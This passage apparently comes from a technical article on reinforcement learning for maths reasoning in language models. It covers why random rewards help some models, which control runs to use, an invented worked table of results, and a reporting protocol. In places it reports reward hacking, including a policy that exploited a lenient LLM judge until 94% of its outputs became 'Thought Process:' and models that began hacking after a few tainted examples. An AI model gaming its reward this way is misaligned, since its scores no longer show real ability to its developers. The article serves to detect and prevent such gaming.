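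Chen and colleagues favour a third explanation, that random rewards help strong models. A distilled version of Llama improved about as much as Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B didn't. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also failed to improve when they trained it on harder problems. But they say the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, so memorisation could still explain its gain.

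Their theory has a gap as well. It measures how much advantage random scores take away from correct answers compared with perfect scores. If n of G answers are correct, the average loss is:

n × (G − n) / G

In a group of 16 answers, the loss is 4 when half are correct and 1.75 when 14 are, so a strong model loses less. But the loss is also 1.75 when only two are correct. In every case, it equals the whole advantage that perfect scores would have given, because random scores give correct answers no average advantage, however strong the model is. The formula may explain why training disturbs strong models less, but not why they improve.

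Newer evidence fits none of the three accounts completely. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained successive checkpoints of OLMo-2, one of the models that hadn't benefited before, on generated arithmetic problems. With random rewards, the last checkpoint from general pre-training gained 4.3 points on average, while a slightly later one, taken after the developers switched to more task-focused data, gained 26.8. Memorised test answers can hardly explain this, since the problems were synthetic.

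The later checkpoint also learned more from identical material. When both checkpoints trained on the same stored answers with the same random scores, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. With another set of answers, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. So the accuracy of the sampled answers can't be the full explanation either. In a test on another checkpoint, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% if the prompt kept its instruction to solve a maths problem and state the answer in a set format. Without the instruction, accuracy never passed 23%. They concede that the policy may simply have learned a more reliable way of producing answers.

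The cause is still disputed and may differ between models. The size of the effect is also uncertain. Chen and colleagues cite work by Oertell and others, who found no consistent improvement from random rewards and attributed the reported gains to training heuristics and flaws in evaluation. Developers can protect themselves without settling this, because the same few control runs are useful under any of the explanations.

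### Choosing the controls

| Control | Explanation it can remove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts, no training | The policy only adapted to the prompt | Habits that only training brings out |
| Random reward | Training helps whatever the scores are | Which information in the scores mattered |
| The critic's scores, shuffled within each prompt | The critic helped only by selecting prompts | Whether the critic rewarded correctness or something that goes with it |
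| Format-only reward | The policy only learned the answer format | Other features that the critic rewards |
| A second critic with different errors | The gain depends on one critic's mistakes | Mistakes that both critics share |
| A second model family | The gain depends on one family's habits or data | Habits or contamination that both families share |

The random and shuffled controls differ in which prompts they train on. When coin flips score a group of eight answers, all eight get the same score less than 1% of the time, so the policy trains on nearly every prompt. Real scores are often equal across the group for very easy or very hard prompts, and those prompts contribute nothing to training. Shuffling the real scores within each group keeps this selection of prompts but removes any link between score and answer. If the shuffled run does clearly better than the random one, the critic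 was useful partly because it selected prompts.

Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about correctness, provided that correctness doesn't influence any other training decision. Developers can break this condition without noticing if they stop a random-reward run at its best benchmark score, because the answer key then affects the result. They should fix the number of steps in advance and use the same number for every run.

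One random control run isn't enough. The 26.8-point average came from eight runs, of which four ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and the other four did far worse. Judging by that split, a single control run would fail to show the effect about half the time, and four runs would all fail to show it about 6% of the time.

The second model family needs a random-reward control as well as a run with the critic. If the policy trained with the critic doesn't improve, the second model may be too weak for the task, so the result is poor evidence about the first model. The informative comparison is between the critic and the random reward within each family.

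Each run by Shao and colleagues took about 24 hours on eight GPUs, so a control of that size uses roughly 190 GPU-hours. For much larger runs, developers may only have enough compute for pilot-scale controls. The prompt control requires no training, so it makes sense to do it first.

### Reading a set of results

Suppose a developer trains two models, A and B, and grades every policy with an exact answer key. The older benchmark was public before model A's training data ended, and the newer one appeared after both models. These invented figures are average accuracies over five seeds, each with a margin of ±2 points:

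| Run | Model A, older benchmark | Model A, newer benchmark | Model B, newer benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, default prompt | 50% | 20% | 18% |
| Untrained, best prompt | 62% | 24% | 19% |
| Random reward | 68% | 25% | 18% |
| Shuffled scores | 69% | 25% | 18% |
| Format-only reward | 66% | 26% | 21% |
| Critic | 76% | 34% | 25% |
| Second critic | 75% | 33% | 24% |

The main result is model A's 26-point rise on the older benchmark. A better prompt gives 12 of those points without training. Training with random rewards gives 18, so most of the rise needed no information from the critic. Shuffled scores do no better than random ones, which suggests the critic's selection of prompts added little.

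On the newer benchmark, model A gains only 14 points, and learning the format accounts for up to 6 of them. The critic's policy beats the best control by 8 points on the newer benchmark and 7 on the older one. Each difference has a margin of about ±3, so the critic's advantage is about the same on both. The total gain is nearly twice as large on the older benchmark, which may be because model A saw those problems in training or because they suit the way it already answers. Giving it the first part of each problem, as Wu and colleagues did, would help show which explanation is right.

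The policy trained with the second critic matches the one trained with the first, so the gain probably doesn't depend on mistakes that only one critic makes. Shared mistakes may still have held both policies back. Model B gains 7 points with the critic, 4 more than with the format reward, and that difference is only just outside the margin. A fair summary is that the critic adds about 8 points for model A on new problems and perhaps 4 for model B.

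These differences measure the benefit of having the critic instead of noise, for a particular model, test and length of training. They don't measure everything the policy learned from the critic. In the original experiment, correct rewards beat random ones by 7.7 points, but the policies reached their scores in different ways. With correct rewards, the use of code first rose and then fell as the policy's answers in ordinary language became more accurate. That policy may have learned a good deal of mathematics yet finished only slightly ahead on this benchmark.

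### What readers need to know

Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol based on the problems they found in their survey. The protocol includes random and format-only baselines, but not shuffled scores or a second critic.

The report should first identify the critic by its version, settings, answer-extraction code, and coverage. A checker's name isn't enough because its settings also matter, as they did for Math-Verify in Xin's audit. For an LLM judge, the report should also state how much it grades per call and its output length limit. The report should describe the final evaluation's grader separately. Gupta and Joshi note that papers using different evaluation graders have reported different scores for the same training method.

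The report should next give the false-positive and false-negative rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. Without the final rates, readers can't tell how much of a rise in acceptance came from a change in the critic's errors. Reports on LLM judges should add the share of invalid responses and the results of adversarial tests, because ordinary accuracy is a poor guide to either. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the average false-positive rate on single symbols and stock opening phrases was 80.6% with Llama-3-70B as the judge and 14.6% with GPT-4o. In a training run with a judge that accepted such openers, 94% of the policy's outputs became the phrase "Thought Process:".

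The report should show a reference score beside the training reward throughout the run, including at the best and final checkpoints. Reporting only the best checkpoint hides any later decline. The protocol also includes pass@k, the share of problems that the policy solves at least once in k attempts, because average accuracy can conceal losses. Across three models trained on their own majority answers, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% newly learned, while single-attempt accuracy stayed flat or rose. Entropy cannot replace these measurements. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy improve while entropy rose, and also saw entropy fall without any improvement in accuracy.

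Several seeds are necessary because exploitation can depend on luck. Against one judge that gave yes-or-no verdicts, 5 of 10 otherwise identical runs collapsed, so a single run could have made either outcome look typical.

Under the protocol, an evaluation should cover more than one model family, use benchmarks newer than the model, and test for contamination. It should also report results by problem and by category, which can show that a gain is much narrower than the average suggests. In one audio study, about two-thirds of the improvement came from a single template.

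When the policy's own majority vote supplies the labels, reports should give the accuracy of both the labels and the rewards, because the two can differ widely. At the start of one such run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct but 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label and so were still correctly marked wrong. In another run, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

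Reports should say who audited the reference labels and whether the example answers used to train the model before reinforcement learning were filtered by true quality. In one experiment, only 1.2% of such examples contained reward hacking, yet two of the six models trained on them began to hack within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi also ask researchers to release the critic's verdicts and the code. If the outputs are available too, others can label a sample themselves and recalculate the gain when a better checker appears.
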